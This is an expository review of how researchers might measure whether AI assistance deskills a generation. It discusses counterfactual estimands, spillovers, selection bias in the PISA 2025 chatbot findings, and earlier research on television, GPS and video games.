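# Measuring whether widespread AI assistance deskills people over a generation

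## What would count as a generation losing skills

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice. Critics have warned that many tools that take over mental work cause it, and they have said the same of artificial intelligence since late 2022, when chatbots that can write an essay or solve a page of homework reached the public. The broadest worry is that whole generations who grow up and work with AI assistance may end up less able than they would have been without it. Others hope that the same people will end up more able because they had a tutor on hand from childhood. Nobody has yet measured which of these is happening, or whether both are.

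Any effect would be hard to measure, partly because it would build slowly. A child who is nine in 2026 will finish secondary school around 2035 and turn thirty in 2047, so the full effect of growing up with AI assistance will take roughly 15 to 25 years to show. Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026) point out in their review, *When AI performs, what remains?*, that most existing studies of individual performance cover minutes to weeks.

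The other difficulty is that AI use is spreading to nearly everyone at once. Common Sense Media's *Inaugural Annual Study on AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children by a nonprofit that rates media for families, found that 86% of those aged 9 to 17 used AI and nearly a quarter used it every day. The research institute RAND found that the share of American students using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, as reported in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026). The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, from its international test of 15-year-olds, reports that 46% of students across OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Researchers who want to follow a group of non-users into adulthood would first have to find them, and the few who remain will probably be unusual in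 other ways too.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and skill gain

Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, where teachers worry about young doctors who let software make diagnoses. *AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the weakening of a skill the learner already had, after long disuse while AI does the work. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during the years of learning. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, who introduced them with a third, mis-skilling, which means learning a skill wrongly by absorbing the AI's mistakes. Mis-skilling and never-skilling both lower scores on a test taken without AI, and only the pattern of errors could distinguish them. Skill gain is the opposite outcome, in which people can do more on their own after years with AI than they could have otherwise.

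Deskilling, the loss of a skill someone once had, is easier to measure than never-skilling, the failure to learn it in the first place. A radiologist who used to pass an assessment and now fails it has an earlier result on file, which is why *AI as Teammate* treats deskilling as the most visible of the failures. A twenty-year-old who never learned to build an argument has no earlier score, so the only possible comparison is with other people or with what that twenty-year-old would have learned without AI. Never-skilling is most of what a study of a generation has to measure.

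All of these terms describe unaided performance, meaning how well a person does a task without AI. Aided performance is how well the person does it with AI. Almost everyone can multiply 47 by 38 with a calculator, but only some people can do it with a pencil, so aided scores show almost nothing about who can multiply. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that a person working with AI is often more capable, while the same person working alone may be less capable than before. A study that measures only finished work, such as essay grades or tickets closed, therefore can't detect deskilling, however large or long it is.

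### The target quantity

What a study of a generation should estimate is the following. Take a birth cohort, meaning everyone born in the same year or span of years. Test its members on one skill, at one age, with no AI in the room, and find the mean. Then subtract the mean that the same people would have reached, on the same test at the same age, had AI never spread:

$$\Delta_c = \bar{Y}_c(\text{AI spread}) - \bar{Y}_c(\text{AI did not spread})$$

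Here $\bar{Y}_c$ is the mean unaided score of cohort $c$, and a negative $\Delta_c$ means the generation lost skill. Each skill has its own $\Delta_c$, so the results for reading, algebra and map-reading may differ. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (Ru, 2026) summarises a 2026 discussion in which Cash and colleagues argue that the risk falls on specific skills, depends on how people use AI, and does not amount to a broad decline in basic ability. If they are right, a single figure for "thinking" would be the wrong thing to measure.

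The second term in the formula is the counterfactual, meaning the skills the same people would have had without widespread AI assistance. Nobody can observe this, so every study uses a substitute, such as people who don't use AI, people born earlier, or people in a country where AI arrived late. Most disputes about the evidence are about how good that substitute is.

Randomised experiments have the best substitute available, because chance decides who gets the tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define what such an experiment should look for. Their "skilling effect" at time $t$ is

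$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,Y_{it}(1,\dots,1,0) - Y_{it}(0,\dots,0,0)\,\right]$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the outcome of person $i$'s decision at time $t$, and each string of ones and zeros records whether that person had assistance at every step up to then. On the left the person has had help every time until now, when it disappears. On the right the person has never had help. A negative $\lambda_t$ points to deskilling and a positive one to upskilling. This is about as clean a definition as the field has, though Wang and Baiocchi themselves say that how to measure deskilling rigorously is still an open question. When they reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, only 51 dealt at all with the way people's behaviour changes as they get used to the tool.

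Even a perfect estimate of $\lambda_t$ would not be an estimate of $\Delta_c$. Wang and Baiocchi assume that one person's decisions do not depend on whether other people have the algorithm, that people do not act now in anticipation of assistance they will get later, and that the algorithm does not change. These assumptions are reasonable for a few dozen doctors trying out a diagnostic aid over some months, but all three are false for a generation.

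Suppose, to keep things simple, that everyone in the cohort uses AI once it spreads. Write $Y(u,w)$ for the mean unaided score, where $u$ is 1 if a person uses AI and 0 if not, and $w$ is 1 in a world where AI has spread and 0 in a world where it hasn't. Then

$$\Delta_c = Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = \left[\,Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\,\right] + \left[\,Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\,\right]$$

A trial run today gives some students AI and withholds it from others, while people around both groups keep using it. This estimates the left-hand bracket, the effect of a student's own access to AI. The right-hand bracket is the spillover, or how growing up among people who use AI affects someone who never does. Both groups are already exposed to the spillover, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's mean from the other's.

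AI can affect the practice students get even if they never use it, and homework is the easiest example. *Are Schools Assigning Less Homework?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 279 American teachers, 40% of whom had cut back on homework over the previous two years. Of those, 29% said one reason was that students' use of technology such as AI lessens its value, which is about one in nine of all the teachers surveyed. AI was not the only reason, and more of those who cut back (47%) blamed students who refuse to do homework. One Californian teacher in Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) now has students do all lab work in class in front of her and counts homework far less towards grades. Even a student of hers who has never used a chatbot takes the changed course. Such changes could reduce practice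 by cutting homework, or improve it by having students do more supervised work in class.

Expectations about AI also affect control groups. A fifteen-year-old deciding whether to work through French grammar has some view of what software will be able to translate in ten years, and will still hold that view during a term without AI.

Spillovers can be large compared with the effect a trial picks up. Suppose using AI lowers students' scores by 0.05 on some scale, and thinner homework lowers everyone's by a further 0.15. The true loss is 0.20, and a flawless experiment would detect only a quarter of it. Economists met the same problem with college tuition. A trial that offers a subsidy to a sample of school leavers will overstate the effect of offering it to everyone, as *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2019) explains, because extra graduates lower the wage advantage of a degree and so weaken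 the incentive to enrol. *General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1998) puts the economy-wide effect of tuition policy on enrolment an order of magnitude below the estimates from studies of individuals. That figure came from a model of the economy and doesn't imply that spillovers from AI would also shrink the effect. They could as easily enlarge it or reverse its sign.

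A smaller mismatch is that experiments usually dictate whether and how students use AI, whereas in life students choose. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) distinguishes the effect of using AI from the effect of having it available, and the effect on a generation is an effect of availability.

### Selection, effect sizes, and age, period and cohort

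Selection is a difference between users and non-users that predates their use of AI and affects their scores. In the Common Sense Media survey, more than half of the children who have a hard time staying focused on school assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly. If heavy users have lower marks, trouble focusing might account for the whole difference.

Different tests use different scales, so researchers divide a difference in scores by the spread of scores and report the result in standard deviations (SD). The OECD designed the PISA scale so that one SD was about 100 points, and its report *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* treats 20 points as roughly a year of learning, so 0.2 SD is about a year of school. This conversion works poorly for short experiments, where the test covers a topic that students studied an hour earlier and scores move easily. It is more useful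 for slow change. A loss of 0.01 SD a year, too small for an ordinary school trial to detect, adds up to about a year of schooling over two decades.

Age effects are changes that come with growing older. Period effects, such as those of the pandemic, reach everyone alive at a certain time. Cohort effects stay with people born in a certain span of years. AI could produce more than one of these at once. Forty-year-old accountants whose arithmetic declined through disuse would show up as a period effect, and children who never learned arithmetic as a cohort effect. Because birth year equals test year minus age, no dataset can separate the three effects without a further assumption. Testing the same people repeatedly adds another problem. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) mentions that scores rise because people have taken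 the test before, and that statistical models do not automatically separate this gain from ageing or from differences between cohorts.

### How a technology could change skills

A tool can replace practice by doing the step whose repetition builds the skill. It can take time from other activities, so that a skill suffers or benefits even though people never use the tool for it, an effect often suspected of television. And it can teach by explaining, correcting and setting problems at the right level.

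In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI, then tested them without AI immediately and a week later. The AI group scored higher, by 0.27 SD according to Riva and colleagues, and kept a smaller gain after a week. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Students with AI also spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. Because students chose how to use the AI, the difference between those who used it as a tutor and those who had it write for them may partly reflect differences between the students themselves. The one-week follow-up is also too short to show what happens to skills over a generation.

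The mechanisms can also operate together in one person. In Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), 63% of American teenagers who use AI said they get answers to schoolwork from it, and 66% said it helps them understand the work. The shares total 129%, so more than a quarter must have said both. Surveys that record only whether people use AI combine habits that probably push skills in opposite directions, and an average effect near zero might hide a sizeable gain and a sizeable loss.

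The quality of the AI also matters. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a worker who is less skilled than the AI and who learns partly from its output and partly from stepping in when it fails. The learning term contains the product $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the chance that the AI works. The product is 0.25 at 50% reliability, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. In the model, better AI gives the worker less to learn from and makes the worker's skill necessary less often.

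### Harmless loss and harmful loss

Losing a skill that people no longer need, such as using a slide rule, is not much of a loss. School calculators raised fears about basic mathematics in the 1960s, but according to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), those fears proved unfounded because schools adapted, kept the core skills and shifted effort towards harder reasoning. The same article questions whether the comparison is reassuring, since current AI is moving into judgement and interpretation, the skills schools shifted towards after calculators arrived.

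Losing a skill does harm when it is a step towards another that people still need, as fluent arithmetic is for algebra. It also does harm when someone needs the skill to notice that the AI is wrong, or to take over when it stops. The fallback model shows that this harm remains even when failures are rare, because a system that fails once in a thousand cases gives its supervisor almost no practice at taking over. Riva and colleagues suggest that organisations choose which abilities to preserve by their strategic importance and by how much harm their loss would do when the system fails. For a school system that choice is partly political, and people will disagree about whether to preserve unaided essay writing, for example.

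Researchers need to decide what would count as a generation losing skills before they see the data, because afterwards either side can always find a measure that supports it. In endoscopy, for example, after clinics introduced AI that spots polyps, the share of colonoscopies in which experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, which can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts that critics responded that the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced lesions had not significantly declined, and the argument over whether the doctors had lost any skill has continued. Riva and colleagues propose using a non-inferiority margin, as drug trials do, which is the largest shortfall that researchers agree in advance to treat as no loss. For a generation, researchers would have to specify in advance the skill, the age at testing, the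 conditions (no AI, and for how long beforehand) and the margin, for instance 0.1 SD in unaided reading at fifteen.

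## Comparing users with non-users

The easiest substitute for the counterfactual is someone who doesn't use the technology. Researchers ask a few thousand people how much they use it, give them a test and compare the scores. They don't have to assign anyone to use it or wait ten years, so these comparisons are usually the first evidence about a new technology. But they can go badly wrong. For example, three teams studying television analysed the same American survey and came to different conclusions.

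### Television and attention

Christakis and colleagues (2004), in *Early television exposure and subsequent attentional problems in children*, used the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which tracks a representative sample of Americans and their children. The data included daily television viewing for 1,278 children at age one and 1,345 at age three, and hyperactivity scores at age seven. They counted children as having attention problems if they scored at least 1.2 SD above the mean, as 10% did. Each extra daily hour of television at either age was associated with 9% higher odds of attention problems.

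That is a small difference for one child. An extra hour a day would correspond to a risk of about 10.8% instead of 10%, and four extra hours to about 13.6%. Christakis called the result "a significant and important association", but the headline of Education Week's *Study* (2004), a news report on the paper, used "leads to".

Foster and Watkins (2010), in *The Value of Reanalysis*, reanalyzed the survey data with a sample of 1,159 children. The original model assumed that every extra hour of television mattered equally. Without that assumption, they found an association only among children who watched very large amounts, and it disappeared when they added two more background variables. The survey also includes the mothers' scores on an aptitude test, the Armed Forces Qualification Test, information that most studies of children lack.

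Analysing data like these involves many small decisions that another researcher could reasonably make differently. A multiverse analysis repeats the analysis with many of the possible combinations of decisions and reports all the results. *Challenging the Link Between Early Childhood Television Exposure and Later Attention Problems* (McBee, Brand and Dixon, 2021) did this with 848 models of the data that Christakis had used. Early television had a statistically significant link with later attention problems in 166 of them (19.6%), and most of those 166 relied on choices that McBee and colleagues considered questionable.

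All 848 models drew on the same survey, so the answers differed because of the analysts' choices. A conference version of *Challenging the Link* varied the age at which viewing was measured (about eighteen months or three years), the cut-off between "high" and "low" television, and whether attention scores were scaled separately for boys and girls. It also added the child's temperament to the models. A toddler who is restless and hard to settle may be given more television to keep them quiet, and may have attention problems at seven whether or not they watch it.

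Chance could still explain why 19.6% of the models were significant, even though that is well above the 5% expected if television had no effect. The 5% figure applies to independent tests, and these models all share the same children, so one accident of sampling can make a hundred of them significant together. According to the Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published the paper, the team attributed the few positive results to oddities in the data set. Television may still do some harm to attention, but the 2004 result was far more fragile than a single model could show.

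Family background probably explains a good part of such associations. In *The social stratification of early TV consumption*, Kühhirt and Klein (2018) found that, in a cohort of Scottish children, those with less educated parents watched more television and increased their viewing faster with age. After accounting for family circumstances, they found that viewing had no association with language or reasoning at age five and only a very small one with behaviour.

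Differences in family background can make one kind of screen use look helpful and another look harmful when neither has any effect. ParentData's *What studies about screen time often get wrong*, an article on a parenting research website, describes an imaginary world where screens don't affect test scores. Parents with more education and money are more likely to have heard that watching television together is good for children, so they do more of it, and their children score higher for other reasons. Watching together then seems to raise scores, and other viewing seems to lower them.

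### Video games and GPS

In 2022 Bruno Sauce and colleagues published *The impact of digital media on children's intelligence while controlling for genetic differences in cognition and socioeconomic background*. They analysed 9,855 children from the ABCD study, a large American project on children's brain development, which tested them at nine or ten and followed them up two years later. They controlled for family background and for a polygenic score, which adds up many small DNA differences associated with higher scores on cognitive tests.

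At the first test, children who watched more videos had lower intelligence scores (a correlation of −0.12), and time spent gaming was unrelated to intelligence. Over the next two years, children who played more games gained more, by a standardised effect of 0.17, or about 2.5 IQ points. Children who watched more videos also gained more, by 0.12, even though they had scored lower at the first test. The gain associated with videos was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for parents' education instead of their broader measure of socio-economic status.

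The result for videos depended on whether the study measured the children once or followed them over time, and then on which measure of family background the model included. The gaming result is more robust, but a polygenic score captures only a small part of the inherited differences in ability, and the children reported their own screen time.

Satellite navigation is a closer parallel to AI assistance, because the device does a mental task that people used to do themselves. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot gave 50 regular drivers virtual navigation tasks without GPS, and those with more lifetime GPS experience did worse. Three years later they retested 13 of them, and the ones who had used GPS most in the meantime showed the steepest decline.

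Dahmani and Bohbot also checked whether people had taken up GPS because they were poor navigators. Feeling that they had a bad sense of direction was not why the heavier users used it more, which is some evidence that the loss came after the use. But people judge their own sense of direction imperfectly, and the sample was only 13 people. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a significant result will tend to exaggerate the true effect. The study is still one of the few older ones that tested unaided skill repeatedly over several years of tool use.

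### PISA 2025: chatbots and science scores

By far the largest comparison of AI users with non-users comes from PISA 2025, which tested more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies. The OECD asked them how often they used chatbots such as ChatGPT to summarise a text they had to read, to do preliminary research on a new topic, to draft texts for writing assignments, and "to help me learn". Students chose one of five answers, from "never or almost never" to "every day or almost every day", with use a couple of times a year, a month or a week in between.

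Only 14% of students across OECD countries said they never or almost never used chatbots for any of the four. That share ranged from 4% in Vietnam to almost 40% in Japan, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*. The table takes the shares of regular users from the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* and the pattern of science scores from *Student school life and beyond*, the AI chapter of the OECD's results.

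| Use of chatbots | At least weekly (OECD average) | Science scores |
|---|---|---|
| "To help me learn" | 45.5% | Weekly users level with non-users; daily and occasional users lower |
| Preliminary research | 31.2% | Non-users highest; among users, monthly and weekly users do best |
| Summarising a text | 29.7% | Non-users highest; among users, monthly and weekly users do best |
| Drafting texts | 28.8% | Non-users highest; monthly and weekly users have less of an advantage |

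The widest gap The Star reports is for drafting. Students who never or almost never drafted with AI scored 509 in science, while those who did so daily or almost daily scored 481. That 28-point gap, about 0.28 SD, remains after the OECD's adjustment for socio-economic status. Across the three specific tasks, the OECD found that non-users scored about 20 points higher than users on average.

The result for "help me learn" is different. According to the OECD's chapter, weekly users did about as well as non-users after accounting for socio-economic status, while The Star reports that they did better than every other group, including non-users. Probably the weekly users were slightly ahead and the OECD considered the difference too small to matter.

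The gap also changes sign between countries. Schleicher (2026), the OECD's director for education, reports in *PISA 2025* that students who regularly drafted with AI scored 29 points lower in Canada and 36 lower in New Zealand, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 higher in Macao. Canada and New Zealand both missed at least one of PISA's sampling standards, so their figures should be read with some caution. Even so, the range is about 60 points. Either AI affects fifteen-year-olds very differently across countries, or the kind of student who drafts with AI differs a great deal between them, and the PISA data can't show which.

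The OECD writes that the pattern may be due to "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it", and Schleicher adds that struggling students may be more likely to rely on AI. Journalists were less careful about cause, as they had been with television. In the Fortune article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, Hong (2026) wrote that PISA had found AI "has led to a decline" in students' skills, and a few paragraphs later quoted the OECD's warning against reading the results that way.

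### How much selection could explain

The OECD adjusted for family background but not for how well students were doing before they started using AI. It couldn't, because PISA tests each student once. Suppose a student's score $Y$ depends on whether the student drafts with AI daily ($D$ is 1 or 0) and on attainment before AI came along, $A$:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta D + \gamma A + \varepsilon$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of AI use, which is what everyone wants to know, and $\gamma$ is how strongly earlier attainment carries through to the present score. If everything else ($\varepsilon$) averages out equally in the two groups, the difference between their mean scores is

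$$\bar{Y}_1 - \bar{Y}_0 = \beta + \gamma\,(\bar{A}_1 - \bar{A}_0)$$

The second term, the omitted-variable bias, is the effect of prior attainment on the score ($\gamma$) multiplied by the gap in prior attainment between users and non-users. A realistic value for $\gamma$ is 0.7, because students who do well on one test tend to do well on another a few years later. If daily users were already 0.4 SD behind, the bias is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 SD. On PISA's scale that is about 28 points, enough to produce the whole gap for drafting even if AI had no effect.

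A prior gap of 0.4 SD would put the average daily drafter at about the 34th percentile of non-users. Because the OECD has already adjusted for socio-economic status, this has to be a gap between students from similar families. It is quite a large gap, but not an outlandish one if the students who hand over their essays are mostly those who find essays hard. Other values give other answers:

| Prior gap between daily users and non-users | Bias when $\gamma$ = 0.7 | Effect of AI left over |
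|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.28 SD |
| 0.2 SD behind | −0.14 SD | −0.14 SD |
| 0.4 SD behind | −0.28 SD | None |
| 0.6 SD behind | −0.42 SD | +0.14 SD |

So the same 28 points are compatible with serious harm, no effect or a moderate benefit, depending on a number that PISA did not collect.

Some features of the results do point towards selection. If AI lowers scores by replacing practice, a student who uses it once or twice a year should lose almost nothing, because that affects only one or two assignments. Yet among students who use AI to summarise texts or do research, the rarest users score below those who use it monthly or weekly, and all of them score below non-users. Lost practice can't explain much of the gap between the rarest users and non-users.

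The gap also seems too large for AI to be the only cause. At 20 points to a school year, 28 points is about 1.4 years of learning. These students had had access to chatbots for less than three years when they took the test, so AI would have had to wipe out around half of what they would otherwise have learned in that time, including in lessons. The conversion is rough, but even half that loss would be remarkable. Also, the test was in science, whereas drafting essays with a chatbot mainly reduces a student's practice in writing. Someone who thinks AI caused the gap could reply that science questions need careful reading and explanation too, and that students also draft their science assignments with AI, which might account for part of the gap.

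Effort is another possible explanation. PISA results don't count towards students' grades, so a student who gets a chatbot to write an essay to save trouble may also not try very hard on the test. That student would score lower than an equally able classmate who tried harder.

#### When low scores come first

Prior attainment complicates the comparison partly because low scores can lead to AI use, which is reverse causation. Phone bans may be a similar case. In PISA 2025, countries where more students attend schools that ban mobile phones tend to have lower science scores, and the OECD suggests that systems with weak results may have introduced bans as a remedy.

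The same could be true of AI. The OECD found that countries whose students used chatbots more for schoolwork tended to score lower in science. Differences in AI use could statistically account for about 16% of the variation in country scores. The OECD hypothesizes that weaker education systems took up AI faster to compensate. Within a school, a student who can't follow the chemistry lesson has more reason to ask a chatbot about it than one who can.

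AI use and reading skill can affect each other at the same time. Hong describes a loop in which weak readers rely on AI, get less practice at reading and become worse at spotting its mistakes. If this is happening, a single round of testing will measure the combined result of both effects, and testing more students or countries won't separate them.

### Smaller surveys and self-reported use

Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people is the most widely quoted one on AI and thinking skills, but it is much weaker evidence than PISA. Frequent users of AI tools had lower critical-thinking scores, which Gerlich attributed to cognitive offloading, meaning handing part of a mental task to something outside the head. Riva and colleagues point out that everyone answered only once, so the survey can't establish cause. The offloading explanation has the same problem, because the statistical results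 would look much the same if weaker thinkers were more likely to offload. Younger participants also depended more on AI and had lower scores, so any effect of AI is mixed with differences between age groups.

Following people over time should help if the study tracks the same people and measures the right thing. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The waves had 21, 36 and 23 participants, with some people leaving and others joining. Participants solved four mathematical problems and reported their AI use, whether they thought their answers were right and whether they could prove it.

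In the six-month study by Hümmer and colleagues, the share of participants using AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7% (22 of 23) by the third wave, leaving hardly anyone to compare them with. Accuracy was 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest, but this gap reflects the difficulty of the problems, not a decline in skill. Participants could also consult ChatGPT while solving them, so the scores mix aided and unaided performance. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group and that six months is too short to see long-term changes in skill.

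Nearly all this evidence depends on people's own accounts of how much they use AI. The Scottish Government notes that PISA's figures describe how often pupils said they used AI, not whether they used it well. María del Mar Sánchez Vera, an education researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report*, criticises the broad wording of the questions. They only partly distinguish using AI to check a model for errors under a teacher's supervision from having it do the homework. A student who has a chatbot explain photosynthesis and one who copies its answers could both honestly tick "to help me learn".

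People are also poor at estimating how much they use a device. In 2021 Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled 106 comparisons of self-reported media use with use logged automatically by the device or service. The average correlation was about 0.38. That figure covers phones and other media, and chatbots may differ.

If errors in self-reported AI use are unrelated to skill, they make real associations look smaller. With a correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use, a true correlation of −0.30 between use and test scores would show up as about −0.11. A survey could therefore miss a real harm or benefit.

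Errors that depend on skill are worse, because they can push the result in either direction. Many schools forbid students to draft essays with AI. If conscientious students are more likely to hide it, some good students who use AI are counted as non-users, and AI looks worse than it is. The bias reverses if weak students are the ones who hide it. Logging use would avoid most of these errors, although a log of chatbot sessions doesn't show whether the student was learning or copying.

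### What prior scores and sensitivity bounds can repair

The best way to correct for selection is to use test scores from before the students started using AI, so that researchers can compare users and non-users who began at the same level. Students who were fifteen in 2025 were twelve or thirteen when ChatGPT came out, so a test from 2024 might already reflect some of AI's effect. Controlling for that score would remove part of what the researcher wants to measure. In England, for example, the government cancelled the tests at the end of primary school in 2020 and 2021, so many students of this age have no score from before ChatGPT.

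Controlling for a prior score, where one exists, won't remove all the bias, because tests are noisy. If the test has a reliability of 0.8, controlling for the score removes 80% of the bias and leaves 20%. In the example above, that leaves 0.2 × 0.28, or about 0.06 SD (roughly 6 PISA points). This is tolerable when testing whether a 28-point gap is real. It is a serious problem for small effects that build up over many years, since a true loss of 0.05 SD would be no larger than the remaining bias.

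Prior scores also can't account for what happens to students after the test. A student with an excellent score at eleven may lose interest in school at fourteen and, in the same month, start handing in chatbot essays and learning less.

Where nobody has a prior score, researchers can at least calculate how large a hidden difference would have to be to explain the result. The table above does this for PISA, and the break-even point is a prior gap of 0.4 SD. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a similar measure for risks in 2017, the E-value. For a risk ratio $RR$ it is

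$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

Treating the 2004 television result as a risk ratio of 1.09 gives an E-value of about 1.4. A family characteristic associated with 1.4 times the chance of an extra hour of television and 1.4 times the risk of attention problems could explain the whole association. Both ratios are modest, so in hindsight there was good reason for doubt before anyone reanalysed the data.

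Researchers have to judge whether a hidden difference of a given size is plausible, and they often do so by comparing it with the differences they have measured. In PISA, that comparison can be misleading. The OECD found that students who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families and frequent users from better-off ones, so adjusting for background should widen the gap in favour of non-users. If the hidden differences resembled this one, AI would do more harm than the adjusted scores suggest. That conclusion would be wrong if prior attainment works the other way, with weaker students in each social group using AI more.

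Even a perfect adjustment would miss the spillovers, and later comparisons will have fewer non-users. If the gap between users and non-users widens by the next PISA round in 2029, the cause could as easily be a change in who the non-users are as an effect of AI on learning.

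## Short experiments in the laboratory and online

Experimenters avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning who gets the tool. If one group scores higher afterwards, the cause must be the tool, luck, or another difference in how the researchers treated the two groups. Most of these experiments are cheap because they take only minutes or hours. There are now several well-known ones on AI. Psychologists had already spent two decades running similar experiments on video games and search engines, and some of the most famous early results did not hold up.

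### Action games and attention

In *Action video game modifies visual selective attention*, Green and Bavelier (2003) found that people who regularly played fast shooting games did better on several tests of visual attention than people who didn't. But people with better visual attention may simply enjoy shooting games more, so Green and Bavelier also ran a training experiment with people who had no history of gaming. Some played the shooter *Medal of Honor* for ten hours, and the others played the puzzle game *Tetris*. The *Medal of Honor* group improved more.

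Practice at one task rarely helps with a different one. Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet (2018), in *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability*, mention a student who practised repeating back strings of digits for 44 weeks and went from 7 digits to 82, but his memory for consonants did not improve.

Other laboratories had trouble getting the same result. Boot and colleagues (2008) gave non-players more than twenty hours of training on one of several games and found almost no advantage for the action game on a broad set of tests. Gobet and colleagues (2014), in *No level up!*, found that even habitual action players did no better than non-players at spotting changes in a picture. Oei and Patterson (2015) trained people on four different action games, and each group improved only at the abilities its game required.

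Boot and colleagues also raised an objection that applies to nearly every experiment of this kind. Patients in a drug trial don't know who has the placebo, but people in a training study know which game they are playing. Someone who has spent ten hours shooting at moving soldiers may expect to do better on a test of quick reactions, and try harder at it, than someone who has spent them on *Tetris*. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* describes how Boot's team checked this in 2013 by asking people who had taken part in none of the studies what they would expect from each game. Their guesses largely matched the results the training studies had reported.

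Comparisons of gamers with non-gamers have a similar weakness, because anyone who answers an advertisement for expert gamers can guess what the researchers hope to see. *Reaction time and working memory in gamers and non-gamers* used a recruitment platform that could pick out gamers without asking any questions beforehand. Researchers can also hide the question about games among questions on religious beliefs and preferred temperatures.

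#### The effect of publication bias

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers and journals to publish significant results and leave out the rest. It distorts the published evidence most when studies are small. Suppose game training improves attention by 0.1 SD, and many laboratories each compare 20 people who train with 20 who play a control game. In groups that small, the difference has to reach about 0.64 SD to be significant at the usual 5% level. If laboratories publish only improvements that large, the published average will be more than six times the true effect.

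Bediou et al. (2017) pooled the training experiments on action games and estimated a benefit of 0.34 SD, but warned that published effects were about 30% larger than those in the full literature. Hilgard, Sala and colleagues (2019), in *Overestimation of Action-Game Training Effects*, then corrected the same data for publication bias in several ways. Two of the methods gave 0.11 and 0.16 SD, neither distinguishable from zero. Two others gave negative values, one of them −1.69, which would be an implausibly large harm to cognition. Bediou's team had attributed the negative values to limitations of the methods, while Hilgard and colleagues took them as a sign that the bias was severe.

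Hilgard and colleagues also found that the average effect was 0.92 SD in studies from Bavelier's laboratory and 0.22 SD in those from other laboratories. Several of the Bavelier papers reported different tests taken by the same, or largely the same, people without noting the overlap. One group that improved a lot by luck could then count as several successful studies.

The table gives the main estimates, all in standard deviations.

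| Meta-analysis | Players compared with non-players | Training compared with a control group |
|---|---|---|
| Bediou et al. (2017) | 0.55 | 0.34 (0.11 or 0.16 after correction by Hilgard and colleagues) |
| Sala and colleagues (2018) | 0.33 (0.17 to 0.27 after correction) | 0.07 |
| Bediou and colleagues (2023) | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The last row comes from Bediou, Rodgers and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Action Video Game Play on Cognitive Skills*, who registered their methods in advance. They found no sign of publication bias among the 28 training studies. Bavelier, a co-author, is also a founder of Akili Interactive, which makes therapeutic games. Bediou and colleagues' figure is higher than Sala's partly because they included only first- and third-person shooters, while Sala and colleagues included all sorts of games. But when Sala and colleagues compared action games with control games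 alone, they still got only 0.10.

Researchers still disagree about the benefits of video-game training. *Cognitive Training*, a review of brain training in general, estimates the effect of publication bias at only 0.05 to 0.10 SD and finds the unusually large results from two laboratories harder to explain. *A game-factors approach to cognitive benefits from video-game training* found that some benefit remains after correction. It also found that games helped people less when researchers used them as the control than as the treatment, although the control games were varied. Researchers may have chosen controls or tests that favoured the game they expected to work. A recent review described in APP's *Video games might modestly sharpen your memory and other cognitive skills* found clear gains in controlled trials only for memory, which isn't the ability Green and Bavelier first studied.

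Even on Bediou's figures, the effect of training is less than half the gap between players and non-players. Selection probably explains some of the rest, and some could come from players' years of practice, which no training study has reproduced. Bediou and colleagues also found no training studies on anyone under 18, probably because most action games aren't suitable for children, so twenty years of experiments provide almost no evidence about the effects of growing up with games.

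### Search engines and memory

People worried that search engines would make them stop remembering anything they could look up. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on this in *Science*. In one, people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements and half believed it would erase them. The second group recalled more of them. In another, people filed statements in named folders and remembered the folders better than the statements.

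The press called this the Google effect. In 2018 Colin Camerer and colleagues used much larger samples to repeat 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* between 2010 and 2015. They confirmed 13, and the effects averaged about half their original size. The experiment from Sparrow's paper was one of the eight they could not confirm.

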